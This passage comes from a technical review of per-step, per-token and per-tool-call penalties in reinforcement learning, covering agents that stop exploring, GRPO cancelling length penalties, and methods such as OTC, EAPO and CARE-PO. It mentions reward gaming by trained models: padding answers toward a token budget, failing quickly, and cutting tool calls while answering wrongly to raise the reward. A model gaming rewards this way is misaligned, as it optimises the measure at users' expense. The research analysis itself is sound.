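Koenig and Simmons's learner is penalized for every step, including a step back to where it has just been, so staying in familiar places keeps getting less attractive. The agents in MysteryPath were penalized only for steps into the unknown that went wrong and could stay in familiar places without penalty.

A way to idle without penalty isn't always enough to make an agent stop acting. Malegaonkar and colleagues also applied a penalty of 1/845 per move in a task called MemoryS13, in which an agent looks at an object, walks down a corridor and picks the matching object at a junction. The agent's success rate did not collapse. They attribute this to the lack of a penalty-free way to idle, but according to their appendix, the agent could choose an action called "done" without penalty.

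How often the agent succeeds early in training may be the better explanation. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5, while the penalty for even a 100-move walk is only 0.12. In MysteryPath, an agent that falls seven times loses 0.055, so exploring is worthwhile only if it reaches the goal in more than 5.5% of episodes. An untrained agent that succeeds less often than this gets more reward by staying put, and then never gets the practice that would raise its success rate.

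This is the condition $pR > nc$ for starting a task, with the charge counted only where it applies. If a fully trained agent has too low a chance of success $p$, quitting is the best plan. If only the untrained agent's $p$ is too low, the designer has a learning problem, and a charge that starts at zero and rises once the agent succeeds regularly should avoid it. (A penalty on tool calls early in a language model's training carries the same risk.)

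A penalty that the agent can't avoid by waiting has worked much better. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, tested two rewards in Mountain Car, the valley-climbing test from the previous section. One reward was 1 at the top and zero elsewhere, and the other was −1 per step. They extended the valley so that the car could easily get lost in it, and returned the car to its starting point at random moments. If such resets speed up learning, the car was probably spending too long in places where it learned nothing.

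| | 1 at the top | −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Extended valley | Moderately frequent resets help | Resets don't help, and very frequent ones do slight harm |
| Standard valley | No benefit | No benefit |

Each setting had 2,048 training runs. In the extended valley, resets made the car reach the top more often under the goal reward. Under the charge, finding the top was no longer the main obstacle. In the standard valley, the car found the top reliably under the goal reward too. These results fit Koenig and Simmons's theory, although they come from a neural network instead of a table. They don't show directly which reward led to faster learning, because the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each.

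GRPO compares only complete attempts, so even a penalty on every step gives no signal if all the attempts run to the same time limit. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a reward of −1 per step as an extreme kind of sparse reward, because the number never changes and only the total distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. In its experiments, agents with this reward learned complex tasks from camera images quickly and reliably, provided that the untrained agent reached the goal often enough. More detailed dense rewards generally led to faster learning.

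A penalty per step is therefore most useful when it applies to waiting as well as acting, and when the learner either starts with optimistic estimates and updates them after each step or already succeeds occasionally. It is most likely to make a learner stop acting when it falls mainly on exploration, an unpenalised alternative exists and success is still rare.

### Exploring with a limited supply

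Some agents stop exploring because they run out of a resource they need. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, gave the mountain car goods to deliver to the top. The car had no information about the destination, and each "unload" action consumed some of the goods. Under three standard learning methods, the car used up its goods while still low on the slope. It later climbed higher, but by then it had nothing left to unload, so it couldn't learn that unloading there earned a reward.

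A charge for each item unloaded would save goods, but until the car has made a successful delivery, it would see only the charge. It could easily learn never to unload, much as the MysteryPath agents learned never to leave safe squares. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied a novelty bonus by

$$g = \frac{I + \alpha}{I_{\max} + \alpha}$$

where $I$ is the amount left, $I_{\max}$ is the amount at the start and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With ten items at the start and α = 2, a discovery earns the full bonus while the car still has all ten, half of it with four left and a sixth with none. The car therefore has a reason to explore before it spends its supplies, and still earns something for exploring afterwards. A smaller α makes it more careful with the goods.

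On several delivery and battery-powered robot tasks, agents learned faster with this bonus than with earlier exploration methods. The largest gain was for a simulated four-legged delivery robot, which needed about a tenth as much training experience. The bonus isn't potential-based, so it could also teach an agent to hold on to goods that it should deliver. That risk should shrink during training, because Wang and colleagues measured novelty by the agent's error in predicting what would happen next, which falls with experience.

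## Charging language models for reasoning tokens

A language model that reasons before it answers writes out its working in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token uses computing time, so longer reasoning costs more and keeps the user waiting. A model trained only on whether its final answer is right earns the same reward for a correct answer after 500 tokens as after 50,000. A designer who wants shorter reasoning can charge for tokens, much as the depot's manager charges for van trips. The token charge is harder to get right because the training algorithm can rescale it and useful and useless tokens are mixed in one answer.

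### The overthinking theorem

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, explain long reasoning with a simple model. Solving a problem takes $K$ successful steps. At each point the language model can try to advance, idle or stop. An attempt to advance succeeds with probability $p$, independently of earlier attempts. Idling, for instance by checking a result again, adds nothing. The final answer is right if the model made at least $K$ successful steps before it stopped. With $n$ successes, $T$ steps in total and a price of λ per step, the model maximises

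$$J = P(n \ge K) - \lambda\,E[T]$$

Rewarding only correct answers means λ = 0. According to Theorem 1, no policy with a finite average number of steps is then optimal. The proof changes any such policy to keep trying to advance until the $K$th success whenever it would have stopped earlier. The changed policy always solves the problem, while the original sometimes fails, so the original is not optimal.

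But the changed policy also stops. A policy that advances until its $K$th success takes $K/p$ attempts on average, or six when $K$ = 3 and $p$ = 0.5, and it never fails. It is therefore optimal and has a finite average length, which contradicts the theorem. The proof wrongly assumes that, after any number of attempts, there is still some chance that all of them failed. This isn't true of a model that stops because it has succeeded.

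The theorem does hold for a model that can't tell whether its attempts have worked. With $K$ = 1 and $p$ = 0.5, six attempts give a 98.4% chance of success, a seventh adds 0.8 percentage points and an eighth adds 0.4. Without a charge, another attempt is always worth making, so the model should never stop (it would then never answer, which the formula leaves out). With a charge of 0.01 per attempt, it should stop after six.

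Real models probably fall between these cases, since they have some idea of whether they have solved a problem. A model that is sure of its answer gets the same reward whether it stops or keeps reasoning, while an unsure model has a reason to check again. A reward for correct answers allows overthinking and sometimes encourages it, but doesn't make it inevitable, as Zhai and colleagues conclude.

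GRPO, the training method that scores each rollout against others for the same question, gives every token in a rollout the same score. If a model finds the right answer and then checks it five times, training makes the checks more likely too. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base. Successful rollouts repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones for the same question, and checking after the answer had appeared became more common as training went on.

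The other pressure comes from averaging. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. With a score of −1, the penalty is 0.001 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.0001 for one of 10,000. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO, although hard questions alone could produce the same pattern.

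### How much reasoning is unnecessary

Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning was unnecessary. They took 1,880 correct solutions from four models, cut each one off after each successive step, and made the model answer immediately. They counted all steps after the earliest cut that gave the right answer as redundant. On school word problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500), the average share of redundant steps ranged from 61% to 93%. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on a question about the domain of a logarithm, although the first step was enough.

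These figures probably overstate the waste, because one lucky early answer makes all the later steps count as redundant. When a different model, GPT-4o mini, answered from the same partial reasoning, the share fell to between 31% and 60%. A model also has no sure sign at the time that its early answer is right. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two steps in a row mentioned the same final number cut its words by 68%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

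Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by collecting 16 answers at every point where they cut the reasoning short. Across six models and tests of mathematics, science and programming, 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy was 9 percentage points below that peak. The true drop is probably smaller, since the highest of many noisy measurements partly reflects chance. The measured drop was 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 17 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

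### Four kinds of length charge

Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $L$ be the number of tokens. The simplest reward has a linear charge:

$$r = y - \lambda L$$

Kimi k1.5, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, trained with a charge relative to the other rollouts in the group. If the shortest has length $L_{\min}$ and the longest $L_{\max}$, each rollout gets

$$\ell = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}, \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 + w\ell & \text{right answer}\\ w\min(0,\ell) & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

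where $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

A soft limit leaves tokens free up to a length $L^*$ and charges for the excess:

$$r = y - \lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\;L - L^*)}{L^*}$$

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for correct answers. It sets $L^*$ to the median length of the correct answers in the group, so questions that need more work get a higher limit. *DLER* (2025) also describes a hard limit, which gives no reward to answers above a fixed length.

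Finally, users can set the budget themselves. In L1, a method that Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in 2025, the instructions include a number of tokens $B$, and the model trains on

$$r = y - \lambda\,|L - B|$$

The table shows the effect of each charge on the same group of four rollouts. The last row is a gated penalty, here a linear charge that applies only to right answers.

| Charge | Right, 2,000 tokens | Right, 6,000 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong, 5,000 |
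|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Relative, $w$ = 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Soft limit of 4,000, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Budget of 3,000, 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Linear and gated, 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The relative charge deducts a varying amount per token. Two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens differ by $w$ in reward, and so do two of 1,000 and 9,000. The budget charge favours answers close to a target length, so a model that has solved a problem in 2,000 tokens can earn more by padding its answer to 3,000. L1 has a second version that treats the budget as a maximum. In Li and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, both versions cut the average length from 8,283 tokens to about 3,260 and lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 59.0%.

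### Charging for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and a hard question takes 8,000 tokens for a 30% chance of a right answer. If the penalty applies to every rollout, the expected reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the model does better to give up at once. The same condition determines when an agent should decline a task. If the penalty is gated, so that it applies only to right answers, the expected reward is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, and the model should try. But a failed attempt then gets the same reward whether it uses 100 tokens or 30,000, so nothing in the reward discourages the model from continuing to work on a question it can't solve.

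Gating doesn't remove the incentive to guess quickly either. If a 500-token guess is right 20% of the time, its average reward under the gated penalty is 0.2 × 0.975 = 0.195, slightly more than the longer attempt's. The penalty rate also has to be low enough that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a right answer of more than 20,000 tokens would score below zero.

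Failed reasoning uses as much computing time as successful reasoning, so the ungated charge is closer to the real expense. If a right answer is worth only 20,000 tokens, the model should give up on the hard question. The main argument for gating is that a model that gives up early gets no practice on hard questions during training.

Training with ungated charges has also gone badly. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on the reward $y - L/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer that training allows. Qwen3-4B's answers at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but their average length then rose again, mostly because wrong answers grew longer. Longer wrong answers earn a lower reward, so this was a failure of learning. The researchers suspect that constant pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, which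 led to incoherent text.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports the opposite collapse, in which answers shrink to almost no length, even when the penalty on the length of wrong answers has a coefficient of only 0.01. It recommends penalizing length only in right answers. Kimi k1.5 uses a compromise in which a wrong answer earns nothing for being short but loses reward if it is longer than the midpoint of the group's range.

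### When GRPO cancels the price

That a coefficient of 0.01 can do so much damage is easier to understand from GRPO's arithmetic. Suppose every rollout in a group is right and earns $1 - \lambda L_i$. The average reward is $1 - \lambda\bar{L}$, and the standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of the lengths, $\sigma_L$. The score is therefore

$$A_i = \frac{(1-\lambda L_i) - (1-\lambda\bar L)}{\lambda\,\sigma_L} = -\frac{L_i - \bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

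and λ has disappeared. Lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens score about +1.22, 0 and −1.22 whether 1,000 tokens cost 0.1 or 0.001. Lengths of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 get the same three scores. With only two rollouts, the shorter always scores +1 and the longer −1, since, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, only the sign of the difference survives. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so, as *APR* (2026) explains, the price cancels only while the spread in charges is much larger than that constant.)

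*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also shows that correctness gives no signal when every answer in a group is right. The model then learns only from the length penalty, even if that penalty is tiny.

The size of the charge does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The table gives the difference in score under a gated charge between a 1,000-token right answer and a 3,000-token one.

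| Group of four | 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | 0.01 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two right answers of each length | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One right answer of each length, two wrong answers | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Cutting the penalty λ to a tenth therefore relieves the pressure only on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. The pressure stays strong on questions that it always gets right, which may be what the designer wants, but the designer can't adjust it through λ.

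Scoring answers relative to their group can also give a correct answer a negative score. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three correct answers receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after a length penalty, and three wrong ones receive 0. The longest correct answer would have scored +1 without the penalty, but its reward is now below the group's average, so it scores about −0.2 and training makes it less likely. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that this can easily happen when nearly all the answers are correct, such as 15 out of 16, because the average is then so high.

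In a group where every answer is wrong, the size of an ungated penalty cancels in the same way. However small the penalty, the shortest wrong answer gets a strongly positive score, so the model learns to fail quickly. The collapse is more likely to come from trivial differences in length receiving full-sized scores. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* attributes it to scores that grow without limit as the differences in length shrink, but the numerator shrinks along with the denominator, and in a group of 16 no score can exceed about 3.9.

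Several changes to the algorithm restore the price:

- A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses, leaves out the division. At 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the three right answers then score +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and at a tenth of the price they score a tenth as much. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that the updates become noisier.
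- Dividing by the spread across a whole batch of questions keeps updates to a steady size without letting one group's price cancel. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tested this on models that recommend products, where small fractional rewards cause the same problem.
- *APR* uses a method called DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The model then feels no pressure to be brief on the questions it always solves.
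- DRPO compares the lengths of right answers only with one another, so a long right answer can't rank below a wrong one.

### Sparing the useful steps

Even a well-set penalty on total length applies to every token in the response. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and spends 2,000 more on checking. If this is the longest rollout in its group, the score of −1.22 also applies to the 1,000 tokens in which the model solved the problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, call this credit confounding. They also showed that much of the waste comes near the end of the reasoning. When they removed the last segment of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500, they saved 26.8% of the tokens and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. Removing the last four segments saved 67.4% of the tokens and reduced accuracy by 8.6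 points.

Li and colleagues' method, SWAP, divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measures how much each step raises the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. It then splits the soft-limit penalty among the steps, giving a step with gain $g_k$ a share proportional to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$. A smaller τ shifts more of the penalty onto the steps with the lowest gains. With τ = 1 and only two steps, a step with a gain of 2 receives 12% of the penalty and a step with no gain receives 88%. An early useful step still bears part of the penalty for later unhelpful steps, because SWAP scores each token on the sum of the step rewards from that point on.

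Adaptive entropy-sparing (AES) needs no measure of progress. Jiang and colleagues noticed that a model is often most uncertain about its next token around words like "wait" and "maybe", where it may start another round of checking. They use the shortest right answer in each group as a reference. In longer right answers, they lower the scores of the most uncertain 10% of tokens, but only beyond the reference length. They apply this penalty after GRPO's division, so its size doesn't cancel. Penalising random tokens instead reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 91.7% to 88.5%.

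Wei and colleagues shorten rollouts with a program that finds the first sentence after which the model can give the right answer, cuts the rest of the reasoning and has the model write its final response from there. The shortened copy joins the group with a reward of 1, while right answers without such a cut get 0 and wrong answers get −1. Training ignores the opening that the original shares with the copy, so only the reasoning after the cut point counts against the original. Stopping at the right moment therefore adds as much reward as giving a right answer instead of a wrong one.

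| Method and model | Tests | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP, R1-Distill 1.5B | five in mathematics | 47.7% → 53.4% | 9,775 → 3,486 |
| SWAP, R1-Distill 7B | same | 64.2% → 66.8% | 8,283 → 4,072 |
| AES, R1-Distill 1.5B | four in mathematics | 64.9% → 68.7% | 6,467 → 3,048 |
| AES, R1-Distill 7B | same | 74.1% → 75.2% | 4,712 → 2,510 |
| Editing, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | mathematics, science and code | 71.8% → 72.3% | 17,407 → 12,545 |
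| Editing, Qwen3-8B | same | 63.6% → 63.9% | 13,609 → 10,572 |
| Editing, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | same | 80.8% → 79.8% | 14,572 → 10,979 |

(The R1-Distill models are small models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.)

The table compares each model before and after training, so the differences include all the effects of training, not just those of the length penalty. When Li and colleagues rewarded progress without penalising length, their smaller model reached 52.5% with 5,726 tokens. Training without the penalty therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy and nearly two thirds of the tokens saved. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps gave 53.4% with 4,676 tokens, so aiming it at the idle steps saved a further quarter of the tokens at the same accuracy.

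Editing itself had a clearer effect. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, answers averaged 16,739 tokens after ordinary GRPO and 12,545 after editing. Wei and colleagues also tested Kimi k1.5's penalty, which saved only 2% to 6% of the original models' tokens. On two of the three models, it produced longer answers than GRPO with no penalty. They trained the editing method only on mathematics, and it saved fewer tokens on code (8% to 17%) than on the mathematics tests (22% to 32%).

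For the uniform charge, the most direct comparison comes from Jiang and colleagues. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a method with a uniform penalty used about as many tokens as AES (3,123 against 3,048) but scored 62.9%, below the original model. (Pressure to shorten reasoning can also make it harder for people to read, which none of these accuracy figures would reveal.)

### Easy questions and hard ones

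Researchers often say that reasoning models think too long about easy questions and too briefly about hard ones. The evidence for the claim about easy questions is good. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the redundant share of the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's reasoning was 73% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 46% on the hardest. The share fell less for the other three models and was still between 59% and 85% on the hardest level.

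Interrupting a model can't reveal that it thinks too briefly, because the test only shortens its reasoning. He et al. cite earlier studies in which models abandoned promising approaches to hard problems too soon. Their own measurements suggest that the link between length and accuracy depends on how often a model gets a question right. They collected 64 answers to each question from three Qwen3 models and compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions a model got right more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of the right answers and was lower for both shorter and longer attempts.

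The comparison can't establish that length causes this pattern, since an attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong. If length is the cause, extra tokens for the hardest questions are mostly wasted.

Their method, CARE, therefore makes no assumption about difficulty. It sorts 16 rollouts by length and compares the shorter eight with the longer eight. If the shorter half has more right answers, the reward for every rollout is $y - L/L_{\max}$. If the longer half has more, the reward is $y + L/L_{\max}$. If the halves tie, it is $y$. A group in which every answer is right always ties, so CARE avoids the case in which GRPO cancels the penalty coefficient.

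A single wrong answer can determine the direction. If 15 of the 16 answers are right and the wrong one is in the longer half, the full charge applies to the whole group. When the researchers recalculated the direction from a random eight of the 16 rollouts, it matched the full group's direction about 75% of the time in cases where the full group had shown a preference.

The table gives average accuracy and token counts on four mathematics tests. ALP and DAST are earlier methods that adjust the token penalty to each question's difficulty.

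| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1%, 11,586 | 52.7%, 11,078 | 52.9%, 11,200 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 41.2%, 9,049 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 58.6%, 8,371 |
| ALP | 42.3%, 9,862 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 58.8%, 8,292 |
| DAST | 38.6%, 11,938 | 44.1%, 11,811 | 57.0%, 9,350 |
| CARE | 43.8%, 8,154 | 57.4%, 6,907 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE had the best average accuracy and used the fewest tokens at every size. Compared with plain GRPO, it was 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate and used 8% to 11% fewer tokens. Most of the reduction in tokens relative to the original models came from GRPO alone, which shortened answers by 22% to 30% without an explicit length penalty. Training allowed at most 6,144 tokens, far fewer than the original models used on average. A rollout that reached the limit before giving an answer presumably counted as wrong, so the limit itself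 acted as a strong length penalty. This would explain why answers got shorter, even though rewarding only correct answers is thought to lead to longer reasoning.

Much larger savings may be possible. Guan and colleagues used their interruption data to calculate the fewest tokens needed to match the accuracy of full reasoning if every stopping point were chosen with hindsight. Choosing only between full reasoning and none for each question would take up to 71.4% of the tokens that full reasoning uses. Setting a separate cap for each question would take 35.0%, and stopping each attempt at its own best point would take 14.2%. No real method can reach these figures, because the calculation uses the right answers to decide when to stop. The three public methods they tested, one for each kind of choice, all fell short.

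The gap between 35.0% and 14.2% arises because attempts at the same question differ so much. For the same model and question, the share of tokens after the accuracy peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between attempts. A cap set in advance can't adjust to these differences, however well it reflects the question's difficulty, so a model has to judge its own progress as it reasons to achieve the remaining savings.

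## Charging language-model agents for tool calls

An agent built on a language model can call tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, while it works on a question. Every call takes time and often money. Its result also stays in the text that the model processes at each later step, so an early call adds computation to the rest of the attempt. A reward based only on correct answers does not account for this time, money or computation. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on such a reward raised its number of tool-calling turns from 2.2 to 6.8.

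A designer can penalize tool calls in the same way as reasoning tokens. But a crude penalty can do more damage with tool calls, because a search can supply a fact that the model could never have worked out by itself.

### What makes a call unnecessary

The value of a call is the difference it makes to the chance of a right answer:

$$\Delta = P(\text{right}\mid\text{call}) - P(\text{right}\mid\text{no call})$$

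If a right answer earns a reward of 1, Δ is also the model's whole incentive to make the call, as *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Effective Agentic Visual Tool Use* (2026) points out. A call is unnecessary if Δ is zero or negative, and a call with a penalty of $c$ is worth making only if Δ is greater than $c$. If a model gives yesterday's exchange rate correctly 5% of the time from memory and 90% of the time with a search, Δ is 0.85. For a question about the capital of France, Δ is about zero.

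A training program can't observe Δ in a single rollout, because the agent either made the call or didn't. Researchers therefore use substitutes.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer without tools and labels the task as not needing a tool if the answer is right. This mislabels a task as not needing a tool when the model guesses correctly by luck, and as needing one when the model answers wrongly but a tool wouldn't have helped. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), on tools for genomics, avoids the second error with a reward that compares runs with and without tools. The model earns +1 when tools turn a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when they do the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

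With a reference count, the designer compares the number of calls an agent makes with the number in a known solution. This catches repeated calls, but it also penalises longer valid routes, and it misses useless calls that stay within the count.

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether "a competent model" could answer the question without the tool. By that standard, a calculator call can count as unnecessary even though a small model may need it for the sum. The judge is also given only the question, the tool and the input, so it can't detect that the agent has already made the same search.

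The table shows how each test would probably classify four calls, if the reference solution makes one call in each case.

| Call | Worth making? | No-tool test | Reference count | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a yes-or-no answer that the model happened to guess | Yes | Unnecessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Repeating a search that already found the answer | No | Necessary | Unnecessary | Necessary |
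| A small model's calculator call for a sum it often gets wrong | Yes | Necessary | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| A sensible first search that finds nothing, followed by one that works | Yes | Necessary | One call too many | Necessary |

A judge that reads the whole attempt can catch repeated calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge on 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web searches, files and code. It found that the models could have deleted or merged 68% of their calls without losing the evidence for their answers. This probably overstates the waste, because a search that found nothing looks removable in hindsight even if it was worth trying.

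### OTC

Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC) uses a reference count that comes from the model's own attempts. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, assume that each model needs some minimum number of calls for each question. They estimate this minimum, $n$, as the fewest calls in any right answer the model has given to that question so far. A right answer with $m$ calls then earns

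$$r = \begin{cases}\cos\!\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right) & n = 0\\[2ex] \sin\!\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{m+n}\right) & n > 0\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the most calls the agent may make. (The second line is a simplified form of the published formula.) With $c$ = 4, the rewards are:

| Fewest calls in a right answer so far | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
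| 1 | | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | | | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Multiplying the reward for a right answer by the reward for few calls creates a gated penalty, because a wrong answer then earns nothing. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead, the model raised its total reward by making fewer calls while answering wrongly.

Multiplication doesn't fully protect useful calls, however. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with one search and 70% of the time without. Some of the answers without a search are right, so $n$ is 0 and a right answer after one search earns 0.87. Searching then earns 0.8 × 0.87 on average, slightly less than the 0.70 for not searching. The policy that earns the most reward therefore gives up 10 percentage points of accuracy to save one call. The estimate of $n$ also never rises, so a single lucky guess permanently lowers the reward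 for searching on that question.

Wang and colleagues compared OTC with training on correct answers alone, and the table shows how the results changed with OTC. The first four rows use PPO, an older training method that makes only one attempt per question at a time, so OTC always applies the formula for $n$ = 0.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Natural Questions | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 |
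| 7B, HotpotQA | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 3B, Natural Questions | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 (GRPO) | 23.3% → 20.0% | 2.2 → 1.1 |

The larger model made less than half as many calls with almost no loss of accuracy. The smaller model lost accuracy under PPO but gained accuracy on both search tests under GRPO. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty that depends on difficulty, cites a 14.2% drop in accuracy as evidence that OTC sacrifices correctness. That figure matches the last row of the table, which covers a competition with only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem.

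OTC's main measure, tool productivity, is a poor guide to whether such losses matter. It is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls, so a model that halves its accuracy and cuts its calls by three quarters doubles its productivity.

### Models that stop calling tools

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. An untrained model writes poor queries and misreads the results, so its calls rarely earn enough reward to offset the penalty, and it may stop making them, as the MysteryPath agents stopped exploring.

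Agents also learn to make fewer calls much more easily than they learn to make good ones. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which an efficiency reward quickly reduced the number of calls under both GRPO and PPO, while accuracy in some cases weakened or became erratic.

The clearest case of avoidance comes from Ye and colleagues, who retrained OTC on newer Qwen3.5 models. The 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.01 calls per rollout after step 300. The 9- and 4-billion-parameter models never collapsed like this, but the 4-billion model still skipped calls it needed. On HotpotQA, where most questions require combining two facts, its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question and its accuracy from 45.2% to 30.6%.

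The collapse came late in training and in the most capable model, which doesn't quite fit Chen and colleagues' explanation. OTC's falling minimum may explain it better. A larger model has learned more facts, so it more often answers correctly without a call, and each such answer makes every future call on that question count as excess. GRPO then enlarges the difference in reward whenever all the answers in a group are right.

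### Charging less on hard questions

Chen and colleagues' own method, EAPO, reduces the charge on questions that the model usually gets wrong. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them with its tools switched off, so that training always includes some evidence of what the model can do alone. Let $d$ be the share of attempts that fail, and let $x$ be the number of calls in an attempt beyond the fewest in any right answer. The program multiplies the attempt's reward by

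$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-x}$$

| Right answers out of 16 | One extra call | Two extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Early in training, when most attempts fail, the penalty for extra calls is almost zero. It rises as the model improves, without the designer having to schedule it. On easy questions it is much heavier than OTC's. But two tool-free attempts are a small sample. When the model can only guess at a yes-or-no question, at least one of the two is right 75% of the time, and every call then counts as extra.

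Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with plain GRPO on five mathematics tests and four search tests.

| | Average score | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 51.7 → 55.0 | 1.13 → 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search | 36.3 → 42.9 | 2.54 → 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 60.2 → 63.5 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 46.8 → 51.6 | 2.87 → 2.08 |

Across all nine tests, the 7B model made 18% fewer calls and scored about 4 points higher. EAPO also weights some tokens more heavily in training, based on the model's confidence, which explains part of the improvement. Without the reward formula, the 7B model made 3.49 calls per HotpotQA question instead of 1.99 and scored 51.2 instead of 54.1, so the charge itself reduced calls on that test without lowering the score.

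The saving came entirely from the search tests. On GSM8K's school word problems, the 7B model answers 90.2% correctly without tools, and these are the easy questions on which it was supposed to learn not to call them. After EAPO it answered 92.0% correctly but still made 1.01 tool calls per problem. Chen and colleagues didn't include OTC in their comparison either, so their results show that a charge adjusted for difficulty can work, but not that it works better than OTC's.

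### Charging for missing evidence

Ye and colleagues' method, CARE-PO, fixes the reference count before training, so that it can't fall as the model changes. A language model reads a successful solution to each task and reduces it to the essential steps. Their number becomes the budget $B$, and the facts they uncover become a checklist. The cost of an attempt is

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (1 - \text{share of checklist found})$$

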